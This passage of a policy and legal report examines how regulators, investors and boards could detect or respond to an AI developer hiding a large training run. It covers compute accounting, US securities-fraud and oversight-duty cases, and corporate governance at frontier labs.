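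| Declared work | FLOP | Assumed utilisation | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run for a released model | 8 × 10^24 | 40% | 5.6 million |
| Experiments | 6 × 10^24 | 40% | 4.2 million |
| Serving customers | 2 × 10^24 | 10% | 5.6 million |
| **Total accounted for** | **1.6 × 10^25** | | **15.4 million** |

That leaves about 6.2 million chip-hours, enough for 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. This is just below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. On these figures, the cluster could not have completed an undeclared run above the threshold in the 90 days, but it could have done so with another few weeks.

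If the developer's engineers actually achieved 50% utilisation on training and experiments, the declared work would have taken less time and left about 8.1 million chip-hours, enough for 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at the same efficiency. A modest error in the assumed utilisation can therefore make an unreported run seem impossible when it was possible.

Baker and colleagues recommend that the checker assume high utilisation to avoid being fooled. But honest developers with less efficient software would then be unable to account for all their chip-hours and look suspicious. This could happen often, because utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the task, hardware and software quality. The checker could reduce false alarms by using figures from similar workloads or helping the developer improve its efficiency.

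The other proposed approaches rely on sensors. One is to measure the chips' electricity use and estimate the number of operations from it. This estimate is complicated because the energy used per operation depends on the type of arithmetic, the speed of the chip and how often it moves data. The time of day can also matter. When Meta trained Llama 3, the training speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day. Chips also often repeat calculations to save memory, so they perform more operations than the model requires. Another approach is to compare the pattern of power use with the pattern expected from the declared work, but a checker would have to make sure that a different workload could not produce the same pattern.

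All of this assumes that the declared work is genuine. A checker might rerun a sample of it on separate computers, but developers would want strong guarantees that nobody could copy their models and data. Scher and Thiergart think computers that both sides trust would be hard to build, and they say most of the verification methods in their report need years of research. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes avoiding some of these problems by giving each AI chip a tamper-proof enclosure and an extra processor. Together, the processors could certify that a model had used less than a given number of FLOP without revealing the exact total. Nobody has yet built a complete version.

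A regulator checking a company in its own country could manage with less technology than governments checking each other, because it could demand documents, question staff and punish people who lied. Scher and Thiergart also note that physical inspection can often replace missing technology. The regulator could calculate total computing capacity from records that financial auditors had already tested, including chip registers, leases and usage-based invoices. The developer's engineers would have to account for how that capacity was used. If the two did not match, the regulator could first ask for an explanation, then examine the unexplained weeks more closely if the answer was unconvincing.

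### How the EU might look for undeclared runs

Erben and colleagues consider what the European Commission could do with its existing powers and some new ones. They distinguish between a developer reporting too few FLOP for a known model and a developer failing to declare a run at all.

The first is easier to check. An estimate of training compute based on the developer's hardware can differ by a factor of two from one based on the model's parameters and training data without any dishonesty, but a tenfold difference would be evidence that something was wrong. The regulator could add a third estimate based on electricity use. Erben and colleagues accept that this would not catch a developer that falsified all its inputs consistently, because the regulator would only be comparing the company's own numbers with each other.

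Cloud providers' records could give an independent upper limit on the size of a run, though they would be weaker evidence if the developer and the provider belonged to the same corporate group. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments. The study suggests starting by letting developers volunteer their providers' records as proof of compliance.

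To find undeclared training runs, the regulator would first have to know who could have carried them out. The study suggests making cloud providers identify their largest customers, much as money-laundering rules make banks identify their customers. The regulator could also map large clusters using company announcements, disclosures from chip sellers and, as a last resort, satellite images. But a developer that openly ran large clusters would appear on the list or the map whether or not it had hidden a training run.

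A regulator could also estimate training compute from a model's test results, since models trained with more compute tend to perform better. This might expose a developer that claimed 5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that performed like one trained with several times as much. The estimate would be rough, because better training methods also improve results. The regulator would also need access to the model, so this method would not help with one that a company kept to itself.

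None of the methods in the study uses a company's audited accounts. Whistleblower protection depends less than the other methods on new technology or on cooperation from other governments, and the AI Act already extends it to people who report breaches of its rules.

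## When does hiding a training run break securities law?

Hiding a training run from an AI regulator breaks the AI law but doesn't automatically break securities law. Securities law protects people who buy and sell shares, so it applies only if the company has also misled them. A company could withhold a notification from the European Commission without telling investors anything untrue, or notify the Commission on time and then lie to investors about the model. If shareholders have a case, a large developer may have more to fear from them than from a state AI regulator, because fines under American state AI laws are so small.

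### What investors have to prove

Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942, is the main American rule against securities fraud. It forbids untrue statements of material fact in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. It also forbids leaving out a material fact if the omission makes something the company did say misleading. Investors and the SEC can both sue under it.

Park (2026), in *Smith v. The Gap, Inc*, an opinion for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, lists what investors must show:

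1. The company made a misleading statement or omission about a material fact.
2. It acted with scienter, which means an intent to deceive or, in most courts, extreme recklessness.
3. The statement had a connection with a purchase or sale of securities.
4. The investors relied on it.
5. Their reliance caused their loss.

The SEC has less to prove than investors who sue, because it doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the statement or lost money. MoFo's *Sec Lit IQ* (2026) describes a recent Supreme Court ruling that the SEC can make a defendant hand over its profits without proving that investors suffered losses.

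The rule also covers private companies, because it rests on Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, which applies to any security, listed or not. The SEC used it against Theranos and, in 2025, against the founder of Nate, a private start-up with a shopping app. He had raised more than $42 million by claiming that the app used AI to complete purchases, but according to the SEC, contract workers completed them by hand. An AI developer would run the same kind of risk if it falsely told a venture fund that it had never trained a model above a legal threshold.

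Private investors who sue have to prove that they personally relied on the false statement, but those who bought on a stock exchange can usually ask the court to presume that they did, on the theory that the market price reflects what a company says in public. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2010, the antifraud rule has covered only shares that trade on an American exchange or are bought or sold in the United States, so someone who bought MiniMax shares in Hong Kong could not normally use it.

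### Would investors care about one training run?

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The test comes from *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about a shareholder vote (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025, *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*). The Supreme Court extended it to Rule 10b-5 in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), after Basic had publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger. The court said that when an event might not happen, judges should weigh both how probable it is and how much it would matter to the company.

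Suppose a developer has $20 billion in annual revenue, including $4 billion from Europe, and hides a training run from the European Commission. The maximum European fine would be $600 million. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and losing all European sales for six months would cost the developer $2 billion in revenue. The table assumes a 10% chance of each outcome.

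| Possible consequence | Cost if it happens | Cost weighted by a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum state fine for a first violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Maximum European fine | $600 million | $60 million |
| Six months without European sales | $2 billion | $200 million |

The state fine is trivial at this scale, unlike the possible loss of a market. A delay to the model's release could matter just as much if the company had based its growth forecasts on that release. Courts don't apply *Basic* as a formula, and a real investor would have to guess at the probabilities.

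The better a company hides a run, the easier it is to argue under the *Basic* test that the run was immaterial, because a penalty becomes less likely. Investors might answer that they care whether managers knowingly break the law, whatever the chance of a fine.

### Silence and half-truths

A company does not always have to disclose a fact, even a material one. The Supreme Court case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) involved a Macquarie subsidiary that stored high-sulphur fuel oil. A United Nations agency had adopted a limit on sulphur in shipping fuel that would make most of this oil unusable at sea, but Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its offering documents. Its share price fell about 41% in 2018, after it revealed that customers were renting less storage. Investors sued, arguing that an SEC rule, Item 303, had required the company to describe known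 trends likely to affect its revenue.

The court ruled unanimously that breaking Item 303 is not enough for a private suit under Rule 10b-5, because the rule covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Justice Sonia Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who has eaten a whole cake. Saying nothing about it is a pure omission, while admitting only to having had dessert is a half-truth.

For investors, a missed notification to an AI regulator is a pure omission. The duty to notify comes from a different law and is owed to the regulator, so investors have an even weaker basis for a suit than Macquarie's investors had under Item 303. The Second Circuit also held, in a 2014 case about the bank UBS, that companies have no general duty to disclose wrongdoing they haven't been charged with.

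The SEC can still enforce Item 303, which might cover a hidden run if managers thought it reasonably likely that the run would be discovered and the firm would lose serious revenue. The standard is also stricter for prospectuses, because Section 11 covers failures to state facts that the rules require in them.

It is hard for listed companies to stay silent, though, because they publish hundreds of pages a year. In *City of Riviera Beach Gen. Emps. Ret. Sys. v. MacQuarie*, the Second Circuit later revived the investors' claims that some of Macquarie's statements were half-truths.

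### Statements that a hidden run could make misleading

The table gives examples of what a developer might publish while its executives know that they have withheld a notification.

| Statement | Likely treatment under Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI reporting laws | A pure omission, so usually no claim |
| "We are committed to complying with the law" | Usually too vague to mislead |
| "We believe we comply with AI laws in all material respects" | Misleading if executives know of a material breach |
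| "We could face fines if we failed to notify regulators" | Possibly a half-truth, because the failure has already happened |
| "We have notified the Commission of every model above the threshold" | False |

Companies often argue that their general claims about compliance are too vague for any investor to rely on, and courts frequently agree. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the Second Circuit rejected a suit over a health insurer's statements that it had policies to ensure compliance and spent significant resources on them, although regulators had found serious violations. In the Facebook litigation, investors failed to make out a claim over the company's statements that its privacy priorities aligned with the EU's data protection law, but their claims over specific promises that users controlled who saw their data went ahead.

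Companies can be liable for misleading statements of belief, though these get more protection than statements of fact. *Omnicare* (2015) concerned a pharmacy company that said it believed its contracts were lawful. The Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't false just because it proves wrong, but it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut it, such as a warning from its own lawyer. The case arose under Section 11, but lower courts have applied the same reasoning to Rule 10b-5. A developer that said it believed its model fell below the threshold would be well protected if it had a reasonable argument for that view, but not if its engineers had counted 3 × 10^25 FLOP and its lawyers had told it to notify.

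Safety frameworks are riskier for a company than general promises because they are specific. A large developer might state in its California framework that it assesses every model above a certain size before using it internally. Using an unreported, unassessed model of that size would make the statement false. The company could argue that it wrote the framework for the public and regulators, but investors read public documents too, and some of the surviving claims against Facebook concern statements in its terms for users. It could also argue that a framework only describes future plans, which have some legal protection. Coleman, King and Janvier (2026), in *Operational AI Washing*, warn that a company can lose this protection if it mixes a claim about the present with a forecast.

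### Warnings about things that have already happened

The risk section of an annual report is the most likely place for a half-truth, because companies are supposed to describe what could go wrong. The closest parallel to a hidden training run is a case involving Alphabet, Google's parent. In March 2018, Google found that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. An internal memo warned that disclosing the bug would attract regulators' attention, and the company kept it secret. In its next quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. The Wall Street Journal revealed the bug in October.

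In 2021, the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, let investors sue Alphabet. It held that a company may mislead investors by warning that something "could" happen when it already has. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

The same court applied this rule to Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned in its 2016 annual report that outsiders might misuse its data, although it allegedly knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. A lower court had dismissed the claim, but according to The D&O Diary's *Ninth Circuit Revives in Part Facebook Privacy Related Suit* (2023), the judges thought the lower court had overlooked what Facebook knew. Facebook (2024) then asked the Supreme Court whether a company must disclose a past event that poses no known risk of future harm. The justices heard the case but dismissed it without answering.

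New York's appeals court is somewhat more forgiving. In the Gap case, the company had warned that it might misjudge demand without mentioning that its new plus-size clothes were selling badly. Park rejected the idea that a warning misleads whenever the risk has already materialised in some way. Every clothing company misjudges demand sometimes, and Gap admitted that it had done so before. But the same court had allowed claims against the exercise-bike maker Peloton in 2025. Mondaq's *Potential Liability for Failure to Update Hypothetical Risk Factor Disclosure* explains that Peloton's warning about excess stock was acceptable in May 2021 but potentially misleading by August, because its business had been damaged by then.

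A deliberately withheld notification resembles Facebook's problem more than Gap's, because it is a single event that executives know about, and investors wouldn't assume that every AI developer breaks reporting laws from time to time. The wording of the company's risk disclosure still matters. A company that warned only that "AI regulation is evolving and may increase our costs" would have said almost nothing that a hidden run could contradict. Strauss and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of Fortune 500 companies listed AI as a risk in their latest annual reports in 2024, often in boilerplate terms. Investors learn little from such language, and it is hard to sue over.

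### What executives certify

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no untrue or misleading statement of a material fact. They must also state that the accounts are fair and that they have evaluated the company's disclosure controls, the procedures that bring important information to the people who write its reports. Anthropic's executives will probably sign their first certifications with the company's first annual report.

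A second certification carries criminal penalties. An executive who knowingly certifies a report that doesn't meet the legal requirements faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the act was wilful.

The certifications don't mention AI laws or compute, so an executive could truthfully sign them while knowing about a hidden run, if the run was immaterial and nothing in the report was misleading. Signing them doesn't prove intent on its own, since every listed company's executives sign nearly identical text. In practice, the certifications matter mainly because many companies ask senior managers to sign internal statements before the chief executive signs, so someone in charge of research or legal compliance may have to say in writing that there is nothing to report.

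The SEC's rules on disclosure controls could in principle cover a missed notification even if nobody lied. In 2021, the title insurer First American paid just under $490,000 after its security staff found a flaw that exposed customers' documents and failed to tell the executives who wrote its public statements. In 2023, the games company Activision Blizzard paid $35 million to settle charges that included lacking an adequate procedure to collect complaints of workplace misconduct. The SEC did not allege that Activision misled investors about the complaints. By the same reasoning, the SEC could charge an AI developer whose engineers had no way to tell its lawyers that a training run had crossed a legal threshold.

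The SolarWinds case shows the limits of charging companies with control failures. Russian hackers had broken into the software company's products, and in October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its head of information security. The SEC claimed that weak cybersecurity was a failure of internal accounting controls, and that errors in classifying two earlier incidents showed a failure of disclosure controls. In July 2024, a federal judge in New York, Paul Engelmayer, rejected both claims. He held that accounting controls concern financial records, and that a company with a reasonable disclosure system doesn't break the disclosure controls rule every time someone makes a mistake in using that system.

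Engelmayer let one part of the case proceed. SolarWinds had published a security statement on its website that described strong passwords and access controls, and the SEC alleged that executives knew the statement was untrue. In November 2025, the SEC dropped this remaining part and said that its decision did not necessarily reflect its view of any other case.

One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning would probably help an AI developer that had a sensible procedure for counting FLOP but made an error. It would help much less if the company had no procedure, and not at all if it had published a specific false claim about its models.

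### AI-related suits and settlements so far

Investors are suing over AI more often. The table uses figures from Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026). It includes cybersecurity suits for comparison because they often concern an incident that a company allegedly concealed.

| Year | AI-related class actions | Cybersecurity class actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | 4 |
| 2023 | 7 | 3 |
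| 2024 | 15 | 2 |
| 2025 | 16 | 4 |
| First half of 2026 | 15 | 0 |

The AI suits made up 13% of class actions in the first half of 2026, excluding those about mergers. They accounted for $385 billion, or 73%, of the fall in market value that Cornerstone Research measured at the end of the periods in dispute. That figure overstates what the companies could owe, because it includes declines unrelated to the alleged fraud.

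Probably none or almost none of these suits concern a breach of AI law. Cornerstone Research groups them by the defendant's business, such as AI development or data centres, so its figures don't give a count. But California's law took effect only in January 2026, and the Commission couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until August. A typical AI suit accuses a company of exaggerating what its technology can do or how much customers want it. This fits what companies publish. Strauss and colleagues examined more than 7,800 announcements about AI in SEC filings and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive.

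The SEC's best-known AI cases are also about exaggeration. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 for false claims about using AI. Presto Automation, which sold voice-ordering technology to restaurants, settled with the SEC in January 2025 without paying a fine. Neither these cases nor the one against Nate's founder involved a failure to report to an AI regulator.

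Settlements in private suits vary greatly. Evolv, which makes AI-based weapons scanners, agreed to pay $15 million in 2025 over claims that it had overstated what they could detect. This was close to the median of about $14 million for securities class actions settled in 2024. Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends* (2026) reports that the number and value of settlements rose in the first half of 2026. Data privacy cases better show what concealment can cost a very large company. Besides Alphabet's $350 million settlement, Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 for presenting actual misuse of its data as hypothetical.

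### From a missed notification to a lawsuit

A hypothetical listed developer in California has a billion shares priced at $100 each. In January, it trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP that it plans to sell in Europe. Its engineers email the compute total to the chief executive, who decides not to notify the European Commission because an inquiry might delay the release. The annual report in March warns that the company "could face penalties if it failed to notify regulators of a model". In September, an employee tells the Commission and a newspaper about the training run. The share price falls to $92, and investors sue.

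The company would first ask the court to dismiss the case. It could argue that the warning was generic, or that the duty to notify had not yet begun, so nothing in the report was untrue. It could also argue that a late notification was immaterial. Investors could answer all three arguments more strongly if the Commission had already suspended the model.

Intent might be harder to show. Congress requires investors to give specific facts that make fraud at least as plausible as any innocent explanation, and they normally can't demand internal documents until a judge has let the case proceed. In the Gap case, alleging that executives received reports about the new clothes wasn't enough. Investors had more success in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026), where the Northern District of California relied on messages between employees suggesting that top executives knew Cambridge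 Analytica held more than 40 million user profiles. Our investors would need the engineers' email, or someone who had seen it. They could use Delaware law to ask for board minutes, which Coleman and colleagues describe as central evidence in such cases, but the minutes wouldn't mention the run if the chief executive had hidden it from the board. If the engineers had never told the executives about the run, the suit would probably fail.

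Investors must then connect their loss to the deception. The shares lost $8 each, or $8 billion in total, but only people who bought after the March report and still held their shares in September could claim. If they held 100 million shares, they could seek at most $800 million, or $400 million if half of the fall came from bad sales figures published the same day. The Ninth Circuit has held that news of an investigation doesn't prove a loss from fraud unless something later confirms the wrongdoing. If investors thought the hidden model was valuable, the price might not fall at all.

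A judge would also have to let the investors sue as a group. In July 2026, an appeals court reversed a decision to allow this in a suit against Boeing, because the investors' expert had listed several ways to calculate damages without choosing one. Most cases that get past these stages settle, usually for a small part of the alleged loss. Cornerstone Research counted three trials in the first half of 2026, and defendants won two.

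The process can also take many years. Investors filed their main complaint against Facebook in October 2018, and in February 2026 the court was still deciding which of their claims could go ahead.

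## What do boards see, and what must they look for?

A chief executive who wants to hide a training run from a regulator may have to hide it from the company's directors too. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the largest spending decisions and can demand almost any company record, so no other financial observer has as much power to find a run and stop it. But most directors of a large company spend only a few days a month on the job and depend on management for nearly everything they know about the company. Under Delaware law, they are liable for failing to oversee the company only if the failure is extreme.

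### What normally reaches directors

The board of a large company typically meets four to eight times a year, and management sends the directors a pack of documents before each meeting. The table shows what an AI developer's pack would normally contain.

| What directors usually receive | What it shows about training runs |
|---|---|
| The annual budget, and spending against it | Total research compute, rarely divided by model |
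| Contracts above a set value | How much capacity the company will have, and who supplies it |
| Plans for major releases | The purpose and safety tests of models the company intends to sell |
| Reports from auditors and lawyers | Disputes, investigations and weak controls that someone has already noticed |

Management doesn't normally tell the board which team has which chips, or how many FLOP each model has used. Directors regard these as operating details, like an airline's daily crew rota.

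Most boards require management to get their approval for contracts above a set value. If the limit were $100 million, a developer would need board approval to rent chips for a $225 million run under a single contract. If it moved chips from other research instead, the board would have no contract to approve. The run could also start and finish between two quarterly meetings.

Directors can always ask for more information, such as a list of every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, with the date of any notice to a regulator. The list would fit on one page, and the engineers already have the figures. But a director has to know that the thresholds exist to ask for it, and has to trust the people who compile it.

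### OpenAI's board before November 2023

OpenAI's directors had broad formal powers but complained that they learned of important events late. In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left. They have since described what they were told, most recently in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The trial began in April 2026.

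Toner said in 2024 that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and she repeated under oath that directors found out through social media. She also testified that she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things", according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure needed its leaders to keep the board informed, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

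The journalist Keach Hagey describes a more serious gap in her 2025 book on Altman, *The Optimist*. Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the approval of the safety board it shared with OpenAI, and OpenAI's independent directors found out only when an employee mentioned it to one of them in a corridor.

In OpenAI's 2024 reply, its chair, Bret Taylor, and another director, Larry Summers, played down the importance of the ChatGPT launch. They wrote that the company had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. They also cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which examined more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the board had dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the company's finances.

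All these witnesses have a stake in the dispute. Toner and McCauley had voted to remove Altman. Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Musk's lawyers used testimony from Toner and other former insiders to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), while Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI himself. Still, the two sides seem to disagree more about whether the board needed notice of ChatGPT than about whether it got any.

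None of this testimony concerns a hidden training run. If Taylor and Summers are right, ChatGPT used an existing model, so its launch is weak evidence of whether directors knew about large runs. Three of the six directors in November 2023 also worked at OpenAI, including its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who could hardly have missed a large run. The case is better evidence about the outside directors, because if they could miss a public product launch, they could probably also miss a training run that only the engineers could see.

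### The oversight duty and its cases

When directors fail to notice wrongdoing, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. In Delaware, such suits rest on the oversight duty, often called the Caremark duty after the case that established it. This duty requires directors to set up a reporting system in good faith and to act on the warnings it produces.

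Directors can breach their duty of oversight by failing to set up any reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it. In both cases, shareholders must prove bad faith. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes bad faith as a sustained or systematic failure of oversight or a conscious disregard of red flags. A director who read the board papers carelessly and missed something important has not breached the duty.

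*Caremark* (1996) involved a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after its staff illegally paid doctors in connection with patient referrals. The judge, William Allen, approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. He thought the shareholders' legal theory was possibly the hardest in corporate law to win on.

*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) is the closest of the main cases to a missed AI notification, because the company had failed to send required reports to the government. AmSouth, an Alabama bank, had not reported suspicious transactions as federal law required, and it paid $50 million in fines and penalties. Delaware's Supreme Court rejected the suit against the bank's directors because they had set up a compliance department that reported to them, and nobody had shown that a warning reached them. The court also confirmed that the oversight duty is part of the duty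 of loyalty, so a charter clause that excuses carelessness doesn't protect a director who breaches the oversight duty.

Shareholders did better in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received worrying test results, but the board had no committee or regular process for hearing about food safety. In a review of the cases, the corporate lawyer Patrick Meson explains that this was enough for the suit to proceed, although nobody had shown that the directors ignored a specific warning. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food safety regulations, but the court said management's compliance work did not show that the board had any system of its own.

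In the *Boeing* case (2021), the court applied the same reasoning to aircraft. Boeing's board had no committee responsible for safety and received no regular reports on it. After a 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the directors relied largely on management's assurances. A second crashed in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people. The judge let shareholders pursue both kinds of claim: that the board had no system for monitoring safety before the first crash, and that it ignored the crash as a warning.

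*McDonald's* (2023) extended the duty from directors to executives. Shareholders accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring sexual harassment and of committing it himself. The judge held that officers must watch for problems in their own area and report serious ones upwards. At an AI developer, this would probably apply to whoever is responsible for complying with AI laws, and it could also apply to the head of research.

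In *Marchand*, *Boeing* and *McDonald's*, the judges were deciding whether a claim could go forward, so they assumed the shareholders' allegations were true. They had not held a trial, and they did not decide whether the defendants had in fact acted in bad faith.

### Is AI reporting important enough for the board?

After *Marchand*, a board must set up its own monitoring for risks that are "mission-critical", meaning central to the company's business or its legal compliance. Meson calls this a company-specific test. Monitoring for money laundering is mission-critical for a bank, for example, as content moderation is for a social network. No Delaware court has decided whether AI reporting laws are mission-critical for a company that trains the most advanced models.

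Shareholders would have a good argument at a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which sells little except access to its models. The European Commission could cut off much of such a company's European revenue by restricting a model. In the *Clovis Oncology* case (2019), a Delaware judge let a suit proceed against directors of a drug company that depended on one experimental cancer treatment. The directors had allegedly ignored reports that managers were breaking the rules for counting the drug's successes in a clinical trial. Compliance with those rules was central because the company had almost nothing to sell besides that drug.

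The reporting duties are now law, which also helps shareholders. In 2022, a Delaware judge dismissed an oversight suit against the directors of SolarWinds over the Russian hack. He accepted that cybersecurity was mission-critical for a software company, but found that the directors had not caused the company to break any law and that their weak oversight fell short of bad faith. A board that let its company ignore the EU's AI Act could not argue that no law was broken.

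Directors also have good counterarguments. The tainted ice cream and the faulty aircraft killed people, but a late notification need not harm anybody, since a developer might test a model thoroughly, use it safely and still forget to file the form. A judge in another Delaware case wrote in 2023 that the oversight duty is not for everyday business problems, and a missed deadline with a $1 million penalty might look like one. The argument that AI reporting is central is also weaker at Google or Meta, which earn most of their money from advertising, than at a company that only develops models.

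For a company that only develops models, safety regulation as a whole is probably mission-critical, and counting compute a necessary part of complying with it. A board can't know whether the company owes the Commission a notification unless somebody is counting. But this would only oblige the board to have a monitoring system. Money-laundering checks are central to banking, yet the directors of AmSouth, a bank, won because they had a monitoring system and had not seen it fail.

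The system could be simple, and directors wouldn't need to understand how engineers train a model. The company could make one person responsible for estimating the FLOP in each planned run and another for checking the estimate against the legal thresholds. A board committee could then receive a list of the runs every quarter, and hear immediately if the two people disagree. This would defeat most claims that the board had no system at all.

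### Safety reports that must reach the board

California now requires large frontier developers to give their directors some information whether or not they ask for it. Under SB 53, these companies must run an anonymous internal channel for staff who believe that the company has broken the Act or that its work poses a serious danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The company must share these reports, and its responses, with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If a report accuses a particular officer or director, the company may withhold it from them, so a chief executive accused of ordering an evasion need not learn who else knows about it.

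The channel covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which may leave out finance staff and the engineers who schedule work on a cluster. Failing to notify the European Commission doesn't break SB 53, so an employee who knew only about such a failure would have no guaranteed route to the board unless the model also seemed dangerous. A company can voluntarily accept a wider range of reports, and it would be sensible to do so.

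In Europe, the general-purpose AI code of practice, whose final text the European Commission received in July 2025, gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to make a supervisory body, such as the board or an independent council, responsible for overseeing how they manage systemic risk, and to give that body assurance that the process works. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The code does not require directors to see FLOP totals, but a board that oversees systemic risk should at least ask which models exceed the Act's compute threshold.

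Companies have also made voluntary commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has sections on regular risk reports, outside review of those reports and internal governance. A 2024 version required the official in charge of the policy to update the board regularly on substantial breaches. Such updates would make directors more likely to hear of a run that skipped the company's safety process, but the company can change the policy.

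### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out the four layers of control in the one-page document:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and prevent models from gaining unintended access to computer systems.
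2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The committee must also make sure the company fixes the problems these reports identify, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. This could give outside directors regular information from people other than the chief executive, which OpenAI's former directors say they lacked.

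The Accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". On legislation, it says only that turning the steps into law over time may make sense. It appoints no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, so the six committees may receive quite different kinds of report. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

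None of the layers is about compute. But the controls are supposed to monitor models during training, so someone will need a list of those models, and adding a FLOP estimate for each would be easy.

The companies met members of the administration's AI task force on December 3. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports they agreed that by December 31 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they would put the internal controls in place. They also committed to having minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. They made a looser commitment on the board committee, saying they "will aim to" have one meet by the same date to review compliance. The signatories also plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which Crowell & Moring warns could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies'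 alleged coordination to slow the pace of AI development.

A company could abandon the Accord without breaking any law. But once a committee receives an auditor's report, its members have the knowledge that the oversight duty concerns, and the Accord being voluntary doesn't change that.

### Who chooses the directors

Whether a committee asks hard questions depends partly on who can remove its members. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and that public shareholders cannot outvote it. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, they can remove the directors they elect but can't dismiss the chief executive directly.

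The seven founders jointly control a share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to vote that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The blogger thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust, so its independence depends partly on their continued support.

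Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee whose members, Vas Narasimhan (chief executive of the drug maker Novartis) and Chris Liddell (a former White House official), come from outside the company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* also notes that Anthropic uses an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. She chairs the board and is the chief executive's sister. The structure gives most directors support from outside management but leaves management with considerable influence over the rest.

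OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, which Altman left in September 2024. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the nonprofit that controls the company. Under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, he can also attend meetings of the company's board as an observer. The committee can halt the release of a model until the company has dealt with the committee's safety concerns. This is a much stronger power than a right to receive reports, but a model that OpenAI kept for internal use might not come before the committee in the same way.

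Founders have more direct control at some other AI firms. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chair and chief executive, and his shares carry most of the votes, so other shareholders can argue with him but can't replace the board. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta resisted shareholder activists who tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, then agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the subject. The article also reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, concentrated power with Musk when it listed its shares.

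Stock exchange rules don't fully solve this problem, because they generally treat directors as independent if they have no significant financial or family ties to the company, even if its founder chose them. Meta and SpaceX could therefore each form a committee that met this definition even though its members owed their seats to one person. SpaceX also moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Delaware's oversight cases don't bind its directors, although Texas judges may find those cases persuasive.

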